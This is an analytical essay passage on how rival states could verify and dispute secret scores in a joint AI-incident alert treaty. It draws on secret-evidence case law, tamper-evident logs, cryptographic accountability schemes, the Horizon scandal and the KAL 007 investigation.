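If a cleared reader approves A's score, B has to accept a verdict on a report it has never seen. A would have a similar problem if B accused it of lying based on an informant B would not name. Courts have developed rules for people in this position, but those rules protect individuals and companies against public authorities, so A and B would have to write their own version into the treaty.

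After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. They could appeal to a special court, but neither they nor their lawyers could see the secret evidence. A **special advocate**, a lawyer appointed by the government's Solicitor General to act for the detainee, could see it and argue about it in closed session. After seeing it, the advocate could not communicate with the detainee without the court's permission. Nine of the 13 serving special advocates told a parliamentary committee that this restriction made it seriously difficult to represent detainees. An earlier Canadian procedure had let the advocate stay in contact with the person they represented.

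In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate is useful only if the detainee knows enough about the accusations to give instructions. If the government says that someone attended a training camp at a certain place between certain dates, that person can offer an alibi without knowing who the source is. Five of the nine detainees whose complaints the court examined had faced allegations of this sort, and the court found their hearings fair enough. It found that the other four had not had fair enough hearings. Two of them knew that the case concerned money they had raised or handled, but the evidence linking it to terrorism was secret. The other two had seen little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups.

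Britain's highest court followed this ruling the same year in a case about control orders, which restricted the freedom of terrorism suspects. UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* explains that all nine judges agreed. Under the ruling, a hearing is unfair if the person sees only general assertions and the decisive material is kept secret.

Under such a rule, B would have to make a specific allegation, such as "A's register for March contains no incident above 30", rather than just "A's score was false". A could answer the specific allegation by showing the register to the panel, but the added detail would also help A work out who B's informant was.

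A special advocate for B could read A's report and question A's officials in closed session. A would probably insist on the British ban on contact between the advocate and B after the advocate has read the report, because it would expect the advocate to pass on the contents otherwise. B's engineers could not help after that point, so B would have to prepare the questions beforehand.

A summary of reasons also needs supporting evidence. The European Union froze Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds because a United Nations sanctions committee had listed him. A lower court objected that Kadi had seen only a summary of the information against him, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. The journal article *Commission v. Kadi* reports that in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice found most of the reasons in the summary specific enough for him to answer, but found that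 nobody had produced evidence to support them.

The European Commission had no evidence to produce because it had received only the summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). In its announcement, which appears in Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013), the court said that the EU authority must if necessary ask the sanctions committee for evidence, confidential or not, to check the reasons properly.

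B's government could end up in the Commission's position. Suppose it receives an alert and bans one of A's AI companies. If the company sued in a court that applied the Kadi standard, B would have to justify the ban with only its own score, the word "alert" and the inference that A entered at least 75. B could not get more from the machine, which would be designed to provide nothing else. The court might well lift the ban. B's ministers would then have answered for their reaction, even though nobody had found out whether the alert was true.

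More recent rulings deal with authorities that refuse to disclose evidence they have. In *Protectus* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a company that had lost its security clearance because of classified information. A national court must be able to examine such information, and the company must learn the essence of the reasons. If the national court finds the secrecy unjustified and the authorities still refuse to disclose the material, the court must leave it out of its decision.

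In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) applied similar reasoning to the expulsion of a foreign national. A public prosecutor had access to the confidential information but could not disclose it for the person's benefit, and the court held that this was not enough protection. Judges must be able to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose, and to judge the decision solely on the grounds and evidence that the authorities have disclosed. The court did not require judges to have the power to declassify information.

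A panel for joint alerts could also ignore secret evidence, but the effect would depend on which side had the burden of proof. If A had to justify its score of 80 and offered only a secret report, A would lose. If B had to prove that the score was false and the proof was in A's files, B would lose, and A would benefit from its own secrecy. It would be fairer to make A justify its score, at least once B had given the panel some reason for doubt, because A chose the number and holds the records.

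### A custodian only for disputes

Most of these devices reintroduce a person who sees some of the data. The single judge and the special advocate both read the file, and a summary is worth little unless somebody has compared it with the evidence. Only adverse inference and the exclusion of secret evidence let a panel decide without anyone outside A reading the report, and in both cases the panel does not learn what the report contains.

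A and B could accept this openly and appoint a human custodian who worked only on disputes. If each state entered one score a month, a permanent custodian would read the records behind 24 scores a year, while a custodian who handled two single-score disputes would read the records behind two. In those disputes, the panel would again have someone who could question A's officials and testify about their answers. If both states had agreed to this in advance, the sceptic could no longer say that no forum can see the inputs.

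The arrangement would still provide less than a permanent custodian. Someone who sees one month's report from one state would not notice patterns over time or overlaps between the two states' records. The finding would also come too late to guide B's reaction. The Corfu Channel judgment came almost two and a half years after the explosions, and even a much faster panel would take longer than the few hours B might have to decide whether to disconnect a hospital network.

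A state could also misuse the procedure. B could bribe the custodian and then start a dispute so that the custodian receives A's report. If each state could reject candidates after a dispute had begun, A could prevent an investigation by rejecting all of them. Both states should therefore approve several custodians before the first alert and choose one at random for each case. The treaty should also allow the custodian to announce whether the score was justified. A custodian who found that A's report did not support its score of 80 but could not say so would help B as little as the prosecutor in the 2026 case helped the person facing expulsion.

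For false alerts, this compromise seems acceptable. A truthful state can clear itself by showing one report to one person, while a state that lied must either reveal the lie or refuse and accept an inference against it. A government that would not show anyone a single report, even in a serious dispute, could hardly expect its rival to shut down networks based on its scores.

The compromise is much weaker for missed alerts, because usually nobody complains, so nobody calls the custodian. The custodian could also check data at random, but both states would then have to accept that a person was regularly reading part of their data.

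## What audit logs can and cannot show

If the machine logged every step it took, and nobody could alter the log unnoticed, the states might not need anyone to read it until a dispute arose. The log would have to omit the scores and incident reports, because the machine was built to keep them hidden. Even the remaining entries would reveal some information, and the log would not show whether a score was true or false.

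### How a tamper-evident log works

Suppose a log of joint alerts has eight entries. The operator hashes each one, which gives eight short values, h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h1 and h2 produce h12, h3 and h4 produce h34, and so on. It hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two into a single value called the root. Changing entry 3 also changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. The operator signs the root and sends it to both states.

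To prove to B that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the entry with h4, h12 and h5678. B hashes the entry, combines the result with h4, then with h12, then with h5678, and checks that the final hash matches the root. B doesn't need the other seven entries. In a log of a million entries, the proof would take 20 hashes.

B also wants to know that nobody has removed anything since it last looked. Suppose B saved the root when the log had six entries:

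Old root = H(h1234, h56)

New root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

The operator sends B the values h1234, h56 and h78. B checks that h1234 and h56 produce the old root and that all three values produce the new one. If the operator had deleted or altered any of the first six entries, it could not feasibly find values that pass both checks.

The proof for entry 3 discloses h4, the hash of its neighbour. To keep B from checking guesses about entry 4 against h4, the operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, as in a commitment.

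### Why the states must compare copies

Both proofs start from the root that B holds, so they can't reveal that someone else holds a different root. If a technician opened the machine's casing in March, a dishonest operator could keep one log that records this and another that omits it. The operator could then show B only the second log, and every proof B asked for would pass.

B can expose this by exchanging roots with A, and preferably with a few other countries, over channels the operator does not control. If two signed roots for the same number of entries differ, the operator has signed contradictory histories, and a judge can rule against it. B should keep every signed root it receives, because an old one may be its only evidence that the log once looked different.

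Web browsers and phones already use public logs of this kind to catch forged website certificates, the digital documents that identify sites. Graf and colleagues use such a system as one of their worked examples of accountability. Apple accepts a certificate log only if it never presents conflicting versions to different parties or at different times. It also requires the log to be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year. A log may issue a signed promise to include a certificate before adding it. It must then add the certificate within 24 hours under the older of two technical standards, or within a minute under the newer one.

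A and B would have to decide what to do during such a gap. If the machine held back every alert until the log had recorded it, an operator could suppress an alert by switching off the log. It would probably be better to send the alert at once and hold the operator responsible if its log entry was still missing an hour later.

### What each entry gives away

A log that helps a forum will usually help a spy too.

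| Entry | What a forum could check | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | Whether the approved program ran | Which known flaws the machine still has. A hurried update after an alert suggests that the alert was faulty |
| Alert rule | Whether the threshold was 120 or 70 | How serious an incident can be before it sets off a warning, which would help an attacker stay below that level |
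| Commitments to scores and reports | Whether a state later changed what it had entered | How often a state revises its score, and the length of a report if the seal does not hide it |
| Times | Who was late, or quit before the other side had the answer | That something has happened, if a state posts outside its usual schedule |
| Participants | Which states have to answer questions | Which states cooperate, and which one dropped out this month |
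| Output | Whether ministers described the alert correctly | That both states entered at least 20, if there was an alert, since neither can enter more than 100 |
| Access attempts | Whether somebody tried to open the machine or change its program | Which intrusions the operators notice, and so which they probably miss |

Timestamps are the hardest part of the log to make safe. Suppose each state normally posts a sealed score on the first of the month, and A posts a new one at three in the morning on the 14th. B can't open the seal but has good reason to think something has gone wrong in A. B might put its networks on alert before the machine has computed anything. A could also bluff by posting an empty seal, which would have the same effect.

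Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, discuss the same danger in police surveillance. In an area with little crime, a criminal gang might change its behaviour on seeing that a local judge had posted a sealed order. They suggest that a higher court could post on the judge's behalf, or that the judge could use a signature that proves only that some judge in a group signed. Neither remedy would help much with only two states, because B would know that any entry it had not posted itself came from A.

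A and B could instead post entries of equal length at fixed times, whether or not anything had changed. If they posted every hour, new scores would be delayed by half an hour on average. They should run the alert computation less often than they post, though, so that B could not find A's score by varying its own entries.

### Secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues designed their system for American courts, which can order technology companies to hand over a suspect's data. The judge often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the suspect. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many of their sealed orders, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the type of crime and the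 date the seal expires.

The cryptographic version replaces most of the cover sheet with a public log:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the data fall within the order and the request.

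Anyone can check the proofs without learning who the suspect is. An agency that altered the order to obtain more data could not produce a valid proof, and the public would see that. According to MIT News, a court that decided not to release an order would also reveal that it had refused. The courts can use secure computation to show the public how many orders they have issued in total without revealing anything about any single case.

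The tests ran on one computer with 16 processor cores, which simulated all the courts, so the times do not include ordinary internet delays.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Add up figures from 300 judges, with every judge taking part in the whole computation | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges, with 12 appeal courts doing the work on hidden shares | Under 20 seconds |
| Create a proof about sealed documents | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
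| Check that two sealed documents match | A few milliseconds |
| Check that a sealed document matches one of 1,000 others | About a third of a second |

Counting how many judges exceeded a given number was much slower than adding, and took tens of minutes in the largest tests. Each proof was only 287 bytes long, but the keys for creating proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Neither the running time nor the key size would be a problem for two governments using a single threshold.

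A could use the last proof in the table to show that its score matches one of the incident reports its companies sealed this month, without revealing which report it is and therefore which company had the incident. The states would have to limit the choice to recent reports, or a dishonest ministry could match its score to an old report that suited it.

Frankle and colleagues write that the match between logged events and real ones "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". Their design relies partly on the participants watching each other. If an agency seals one request and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge. If the company seals something other than what it hands over, the agency can report it. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story. The last safeguard is a trial, where a judge can refuse evidence that has no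 matching entries in the log.

A ministry and an AI company that both wanted to hide an incident would be in the same position as the colluding agency and company, except that no trial would follow. The police eventually need to use their data in court, but A may never need to mention an escaped agent to anyone. The American design also assumes that the courts follow the rules and post every order. A and B have no participant that both would trust that much.

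### Secret laws

In the surveillance system, the public knows the rules and only the documents are secret. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, address the harder problem of rules that are secret too. They focus mainly on the US court that oversees national security surveillance, which meets in secret. Frankle and colleagues note that this court has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders.

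In Goldwasser and Park's scheme, officials post commitments to their records and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the hidden records comply with the hidden rules. Nobody can back-date a record, and officials must account for deletions. The records stay private even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which matters for secrets a state wants to keep for decades. The scheme can run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and a simpler version with weaker guarantees can run on Bitcoin. A variant can make an official body pay a fee based on what its records contain, such as a fine for breaking a regulation, while keeping the records private.

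A and B could use this to hide their threshold from attackers. Other countries could then check that the June alert followed the same rule as the May alert, without knowing the rule. The fee could also suit some duties in an alert treaty. For example, A might have to pay for sealing a report three days late, without revealing which report it was.

Outsiders could not tell whether a hidden rule was sensible. If the threshold were so high that no alert ever went out, every proof that the rule had been followed would still pass. A state that joined later, or a parliament asked to approve the treaty, could not criticise the rule without seeing it. For a simple threshold, secrecy probably isn't worth the loss of outside scrutiny.

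### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Logs can also expose the private data of people who use a system. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request, it may send it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers meant to process the request, return an answer and delete the data. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer fixing a fault may accidentally copy users' data into a log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that these servers therefore have no general-purpose logging and no remote login for engineers. Only log entries in a form that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave a server.

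Apple does record the fingerprint of every version of the software in a public log, and it can't remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. Apple promised to publish each version for inspection within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update came out, whichever was sooner. Rival states would want to inspect a program before they used it, because a flaw that outsiders found after three months could already have caused a false alert.

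On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second log, which lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the system so that nobody can add a tampered machine unnoticed. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the software attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. A and B could adapt this by choosing one vendor each, so that a forger would have to defeat both vendors' hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

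People still check parts of the system. Apple hired an independent auditor to examine its controls over how it prepares servers for use, and Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Apple's devices use the protocol the company describes and that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. But they found that the live service skipped a check that appears in the published source code. Researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from source to check whether the two match, so they had to reverse-engineer the finished programs and test the service directly.

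The design also makes complaints harder to support. If the service gives a user a harmful answer, Apple should have no copy of the exchange, and the user has to rely on whatever the device kept. A machine custodian that deleted everything in this way could give a forum good evidence about its program but almost none about a disputed alert. So A and B would need to add sealed scores and reports to the log, and each would need to keep the random numbers that open its own seals.

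### The Post Office Horizon case

In the British Post Office scandal, the state-owned Post Office had detailed records that the people it accused could not use. From 1999 it installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much there should have been. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference.

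Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. To continue trading, sub-postmasters had to accept the figure at the end of each accounting period, and they could object only by contacting the Post Office separately. Some who couldn't pay declared cash they did not have, and courts convicted them of false accounting. Their signed statements matched Horizon's figures and accurately recorded what they had entered, but did not show what had happened to the money.

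In 2007 the Post Office won a lawsuit against Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He could not, and the £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him. In 2010 a court sent Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to prison for 15 months over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly tried to get more of Horizon's records.

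Fujitsu kept those records in a detailed store of branch transactions, and its employees assured courts that checksums, short values that change if a file changes, protected the data. But sub-postmasters had no direct access to the store. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for extracts, and its contract covered only a limited number a year. In many prosecutions, the Post Office did not obtain or disclose them.

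A change in the law made computer records harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the recommendation of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster could hardly produce such evidence without Fujitsu's fault reports.

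About 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in the High Court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu employees could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some transactions they inserted could look as if they came from the branch. For several years Fujitsu's log of its most powerful user accounts recorded when employees signed on and off, but not what they did in between.

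The claimants won using more than the transaction store. They also had thousands of Fujitsu's internal fault reports, a list of known errors that the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and testimony from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer who described how his team changed branch data. A log can preserve evidence of a fault, but most of the explanation of these faults came from the engineers' notes and memories.

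More than 900 people had been convicted in cases linked to Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. The court upheld three others in which it considered that Horizon's data had not been essential. By early 2024 courts had quashed only around 100 convictions. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed a similar act. By June 2025 more than 7,300 victims had received over £1 billion in compensation. In July a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

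The presumption has been slower to change. In January 2025, more than five years after Fraser's judgment, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it. The presumption was still in force when that consultation closed in April.

### Who may read the log

Accountability requires more than a forum that can see the inputs. The forum also needs a reason to look, the right to demand the records, and someone who can interpret them. In the Horizon cases, the inputs were in Fujitsu's store and the courts had the power to order disclosure, but for almost 20 years hardly anyone with a reason to doubt the figures got a proper look at the inputs. The sceptical argument that nobody can be accountable because no forum can see the inputs addresses only the first of these requirements.

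A and B could avoid the worst of these problems when they write the treaty. Both states should hold a full copy of the log, and the forum should be able to obtain any entry without paying an operator or asking its permission. The log should have a place for objections, so that B's silence after an alert does not look like consent. It should also record what engineers change on the machine as well as when they sign on, under keys that identify each engineer.

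The fault reports should be treated the same way. A report that the program tests for "more than 120" instead of "at least 120" doesn't contain anyone's score, so the states can share it without disclosing any incident data. It might help an attacker, but both governments rely on the machine and need to know about its faults. An operator who hid such reports would be in breach even if the faults had never caused a wrong alert.

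The treaty should also say who has to prove what. Under a rule like the British presumption, B would have to show that the machine had failed before anyone would doubt an alert. A fairer rule would make the operator produce the attestation, the proof of correct computation and the fault reports whenever either state objected. If these were missing, the forum should not treat the alert as evidence of an incident in A or in B.

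Better cryptography would have solved only part of the Horizon problem. If every transaction had needed a key that only the sub-postmaster held, engineers could not have inserted entries under the sub-postmaster's name. But a tamper-evident log would still have recorded the false shortfalls, and a proof of correct computation would have confirmed only that the faulty program had run as written.

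## Opening the sealed data afterwards

If a log keeps sealed scores and reports, a forum may be able to open them once a crisis is over. Suppose B receives a false alert in June because A entered 80 instead of 30. In December a panel could open A's score and the report behind it and see that they don't match. The third step of the sceptical argument, that no forum can see the inputs, would then hold only until December. But this helps only if A can't stop the opening and somebody in A still has something to lose when it happens.

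### Four ways to open a seal

Normally only the state that made a seal has the content and the random number needed to open it.

| What triggers the opening | Who can block it | What it could be in time for |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's choice | The owner | B's first response, since A could open its score within minutes |
| The consent of both states | Either state | Whatever both governments still want to settle |
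| A date fixed in the treaty | The owner, by losing the random number or destroying the report | The historical record, and perhaps a late claim for compensation |
| An order from a panel | The owner, by refusing | A ruling on damages, or better rules for later alerts |

Only voluntary opening by the data's owner is fast enough to affect a decision that B must make within hours. If a malfunction produces an alert and the two states open scores of 30 and 45, they can see at once that the alert was wrong. But a state that has lied will not open its records voluntarily, and a state that chooses when to open them can pick the months that make it look good. Publishing one state's score can also reveal information about the other state, as a proof about one's own entry can, so the treaty should require B's agreement before A shows its score to anyone but B.

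Requiring both states to consent to every opening would prevent such exposure, but it would let the state with more to hide veto an opening. The requirement would work best for errors that embarrass neither government, such as a fault in the chip.

If the states fix an opening date in advance, they agree to it before either knows whether it will want to keep the records sealed. To make the date harder to evade, they could deposit encrypted copies of the records and split the decryption key among five custodians, so that any three, but no fewer, could open them. The drawback is that all the records would be opened on that date, including those nobody has disputed.

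A panel can limit its order to one score and one report. If A still refused, the panel could draw an inference from the refusal, but it would not have the record.

### When lying still pays

The prospect of a late opening might keep A honest if its officials consider it when choosing their entry. Ananth, Asharov and colleagues, in *Towards Accountability in CRS Generation*, argue that we trust an institution only because it would lose much more by getting caught than it could gain by cheating. A large bank seems safer than a small lender because it has more reputation and business to lose. But they also mention Wells Fargo, which opened accounts without its customers' knowledge, as an example of a large company that misbehaved because it expected nobody to find out.

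Let G be A's gain from a false entry, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and L what A then loses. Lying benefits A on average when G > pL.

Waiting weakens the deterrent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A would gain 10 from a false alert, perhaps because B would suspend training its best models, and would lose 40 if exposed.

| Conditions, each added to those above it | Expected cost of lying | Does lying pay? |
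|---|---|---|
| Immediate opening, with a 90% chance of exposure | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | No |
| The opening comes after ten years, and officials count such a distant loss at half its value | 18 | No |
| There is a 50% chance that another government will be in power by then, and today's officials don't care what it suffers | 9 | Yes |
| There is a 10% chance that A will have lost the keys by accident | 8.1 | Yes |

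If the data were opened immediately, a loss of just over 11 would be enough to deter A. Under all the conditions in the table, the loss would have to be more than 49. With random inspections that had a 25% chance of catching a false score within the year, A's average loss would be 10. Inspections would therefore deter A more than the archive does, even though the archive would probably reveal the lie.

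A dishonest government could also lose its keys on purpose. The treaty would have to penalise a lost key as heavily as a false entry, although this would sometimes punish an honest state for a clerk's mistake.

If the records are certain to be opened, a different problem arises, because opening them also harms states that tell the truth. Suppose A has a grave incident and records it fully. When the records open, A suffers embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps new attacks, for a total loss of E. If A instead leaves the incident out of both the score and the report, the opened records will not show it, and A loses L only if somebody learns of the incident in another way, which has probability q. A does better by leaving the incident out when E > qL.

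If E is 6, L is 40 and q is 10%, A loses 6 by being honest but only 4 on average by omitting data, so it does better by entering less. Waiting ten years to open the data could reverse this. If A's officials count the distant embarrassment at half its value, the loss from honesty falls to 3, while the average loss from omission could stay at 4 because a whistleblower could still expose it next month. Delay therefore makes honesty less damaging to A, but it also reduces the penalty for lies that only the archive would reveal.

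The states could reduce this conflict by opening parts of the sealed data at different times. A panel could read the page on an incident's severity after a year, when A's officials are probably still in office, and leave the technical details sealed until A has replaced the systems involved.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner was flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage and had strayed into Soviet airspace. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, the Soviet government argued that the plane was flying a spy mission for the United States with its lights turned off, and that its pilots had ignored warning shots.

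The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, investigated that year without the flight recorders. Its report listed several hypotheses about why the aircraft had left its route. The Soviet Union had recovered the recorders from the sea but kept them secret. Oberg (1993) wrote in *KAL 007* that they lay hidden in military archives for almost ten years.

They came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, gave files on the case to South Korea's deputy transport minister and a representative of the American families. He regretted "that our country did not tell the truth about what happened", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.*

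Yeltsin opened the records by choice, and at first he opened only some of them. The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* reported that South Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript of the last minutes of radio communications and not the flight recorder itself. A spokesman said the material contained nothing South Korea did not already know.

On 18 December ICAO's council decided to complete its 1983 investigation and asked every party for its material, including the original tapes. Russia handed over the tapes in January. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) is dated 28 May, so the second investigation took a little over five months once Russia was willing to cooperate.

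The investigators had evidence besides the recorders. ICAO staff met three of the divers who had taken part in the search, and talked with officials in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia. Specialists in France read the flight recorders, and a Canadian laboratory read tapes from the Soviet military command centres. An interim report by ICAO (1993) lists other evidence from Russia, including 93 photographs of wreckage and belongings and an underwater video made in 1983.

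The recorders showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after it left Anchorage until the attack, so accurately that the autopilot must have been flying it. The investigators concluded that the crew had failed to notice that the autopilot was not following the planned route. They found no evidence that the crew knew the aircraft was off course or knew that a fighter was nearby. These findings undercut the claims that the aircraft was on a spy mission and that the crew had ignored warnings.

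The evidence helped the Soviet side on one point. Staff at the command centres had assumed the airliner was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft, so they had not knowingly ordered an attack on a passenger flight. Even with the tapes, the investigators could not work out how far the fighter was from the airliner when it flashed its lights and fired its cannon.

The tapes might have been altered during their ten years in a Soviet archive, so the investigators examined them physically and compared them with other sources, including American and Japanese air traffic control tapes. They found no contradictions. There may be no outside records to compare with an AI company's logs, so a seal published at the time of the incident would matter more. It would also make public that a record existed, which the Soviet Union had been able to hide.

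The late evidence had few consequences for those responsible. The ICAO paper presenting the findings asked the council to consider them and proposed no penalty. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* complained that no major network had mentioned the report. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had died in 1984.

In the calculation above, the change of government raised p and lowered L. Yeltsin had little reason to protect the reputation of Soviet leaders, so he was more willing to expose the concealment, but by then those leaders would escape most of the consequences. The victims' families got a much better explanation of what had happened. But it came from a government that had not made the decision, and accountability in Bovens's sense requires those who acted to explain themselves.

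### An authority that keeps a way in

Records can also be opened without anyone's agreement. Some protocols start from a public string of numbers that a trusted authority generates using secret random numbers. If the authority keeps the secret numbers, it may be able to recover A's input from the messages sent during an ordinary run.

Ananth and colleagues ask how to hold such an authority accountable if it offers to recover inputs for other people. They set two conditions:

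- Accountability: someone who poses as a customer can turn the authority's answer into evidence that anyone can check.
- Freedom from defamation: nobody can fabricate such evidence against an honest authority.

The method requires the authority to put the record of a practice run into the public string, with a secret number hidden inside. In practice the number would be far too long to guess, but suppose it is 250. An investigator who doesn't know it can still alter the record to add a chosen amount to the hidden number, say 333. The altered record looks like any other, so the authority recovers 583 and hands it over. The investigator subtracts 333 and shows a judge the 250. Only someone with the authority's secret could have recovered that number, so producing it proves that the authority misbehaved.

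Ananth and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet both conditions when the output lets people work out the inputs. If the machine announced the sum of the scores, for example, B could subtract its own score to get A's, so B's knowledge of A's score would not prove that the authority had used its secret. A yes-or-no alert reveals less, but a score has only 101 possible values, so an authority could guess some scores without using its secret, and a correct guess would not incriminate it. The proofs of accountability therefore assume that the inputs come from a suitably random source.

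They also assume that the authority hands over the whole input. Ananth and colleagues leave open what to do if it sells only part of one, such as a single bit. If the parties are rival states, a hint that A's score was above 50 might be worth buying.

The investigator also has to find out that the service exists. Ananth and colleagues acknowledge that if the authority sells an input and the victim never learns of it, there may be no remedy. An authority working secretly for B's intelligence service would not need to look for customers, so the investigator might never discover it. A and B would be safer setting up the protocol jointly without such an authority, as they would for publicly auditable proofs.

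### Records that outlive their encryption

B might not need inside help if it can store A's encrypted messages and wait for better ways to break them. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose (NSA, 2026). It also said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use.

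*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the NSA had not named the companies or the algorithms, and that the encryption protecting bank accounts and state secrets did not yet appear to have been cracked. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the discovery was unrelated to results Anthropic had published that week.

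Anthropic's results concern lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. On 30 November the company announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on certain problems involving structured lattices. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work needed to solve these problems grows much more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

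The problems are related to two US standards: ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA, which they use for digital signatures. But the attack does not come close to breaking either. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, found that the attack would need vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few.

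The speedup appears when designers enlarge each structured component of such a system. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each component's size fixed and reach higher security levels by adding components. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether improvements will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for using them. NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

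NIST and the review group both want organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because the older systems would be much easier for a quantum computer to break. The group also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. A and B should follow this advice, but a replacement protects only future messages, because A can't re-encrypt any old messages B has already stored.

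No computer will ever extract A's score in a joint alert from a single random piece, such as the 418 that A sent B. But the multiplications in a two-party protocol also rely on mathematical problems that are merely hard to solve. If somebody solves them in 20 years, B might be able to recover the score from its stored messages.

Sealed records present a harder choice, because no commitment can guarantee both secrecy and protection against forgery when computing power is unlimited. If every score from 0 to 100 fits the seal, nobody can ever deduce the true one, but A could use a powerful enough computer to open the seal as any score. A seal that fits only one score prevents A from ever changing it, but a powerful enough computer could reveal that score. States that want to open records decades later must therefore choose between risking a leak and risking a forgery.

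The states could guard against forgery by renewing the seals. Before an old method weakened, A would use a newer one to seal the same score again, together with the old random number. A would later have to open both seals to the same values. Renewal would be harder for trusted hardware because, as NSA warns, engineers may be unable to update the cryptography built into a device during its working life. If a chip's signature method failed, anyone could forge old attestations, unless the states had already stored the genuine ones in a log protected by a newer method.

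A could publish only the seals and keep its incident reports and the random numbers in a vault at home instead of sending them. B would then store no encrypted reports that someone could later decrypt. But A could empty the vault to prevent any later opening. Keeping copies abroad would make that harder, though a rival might one day read them without permission.
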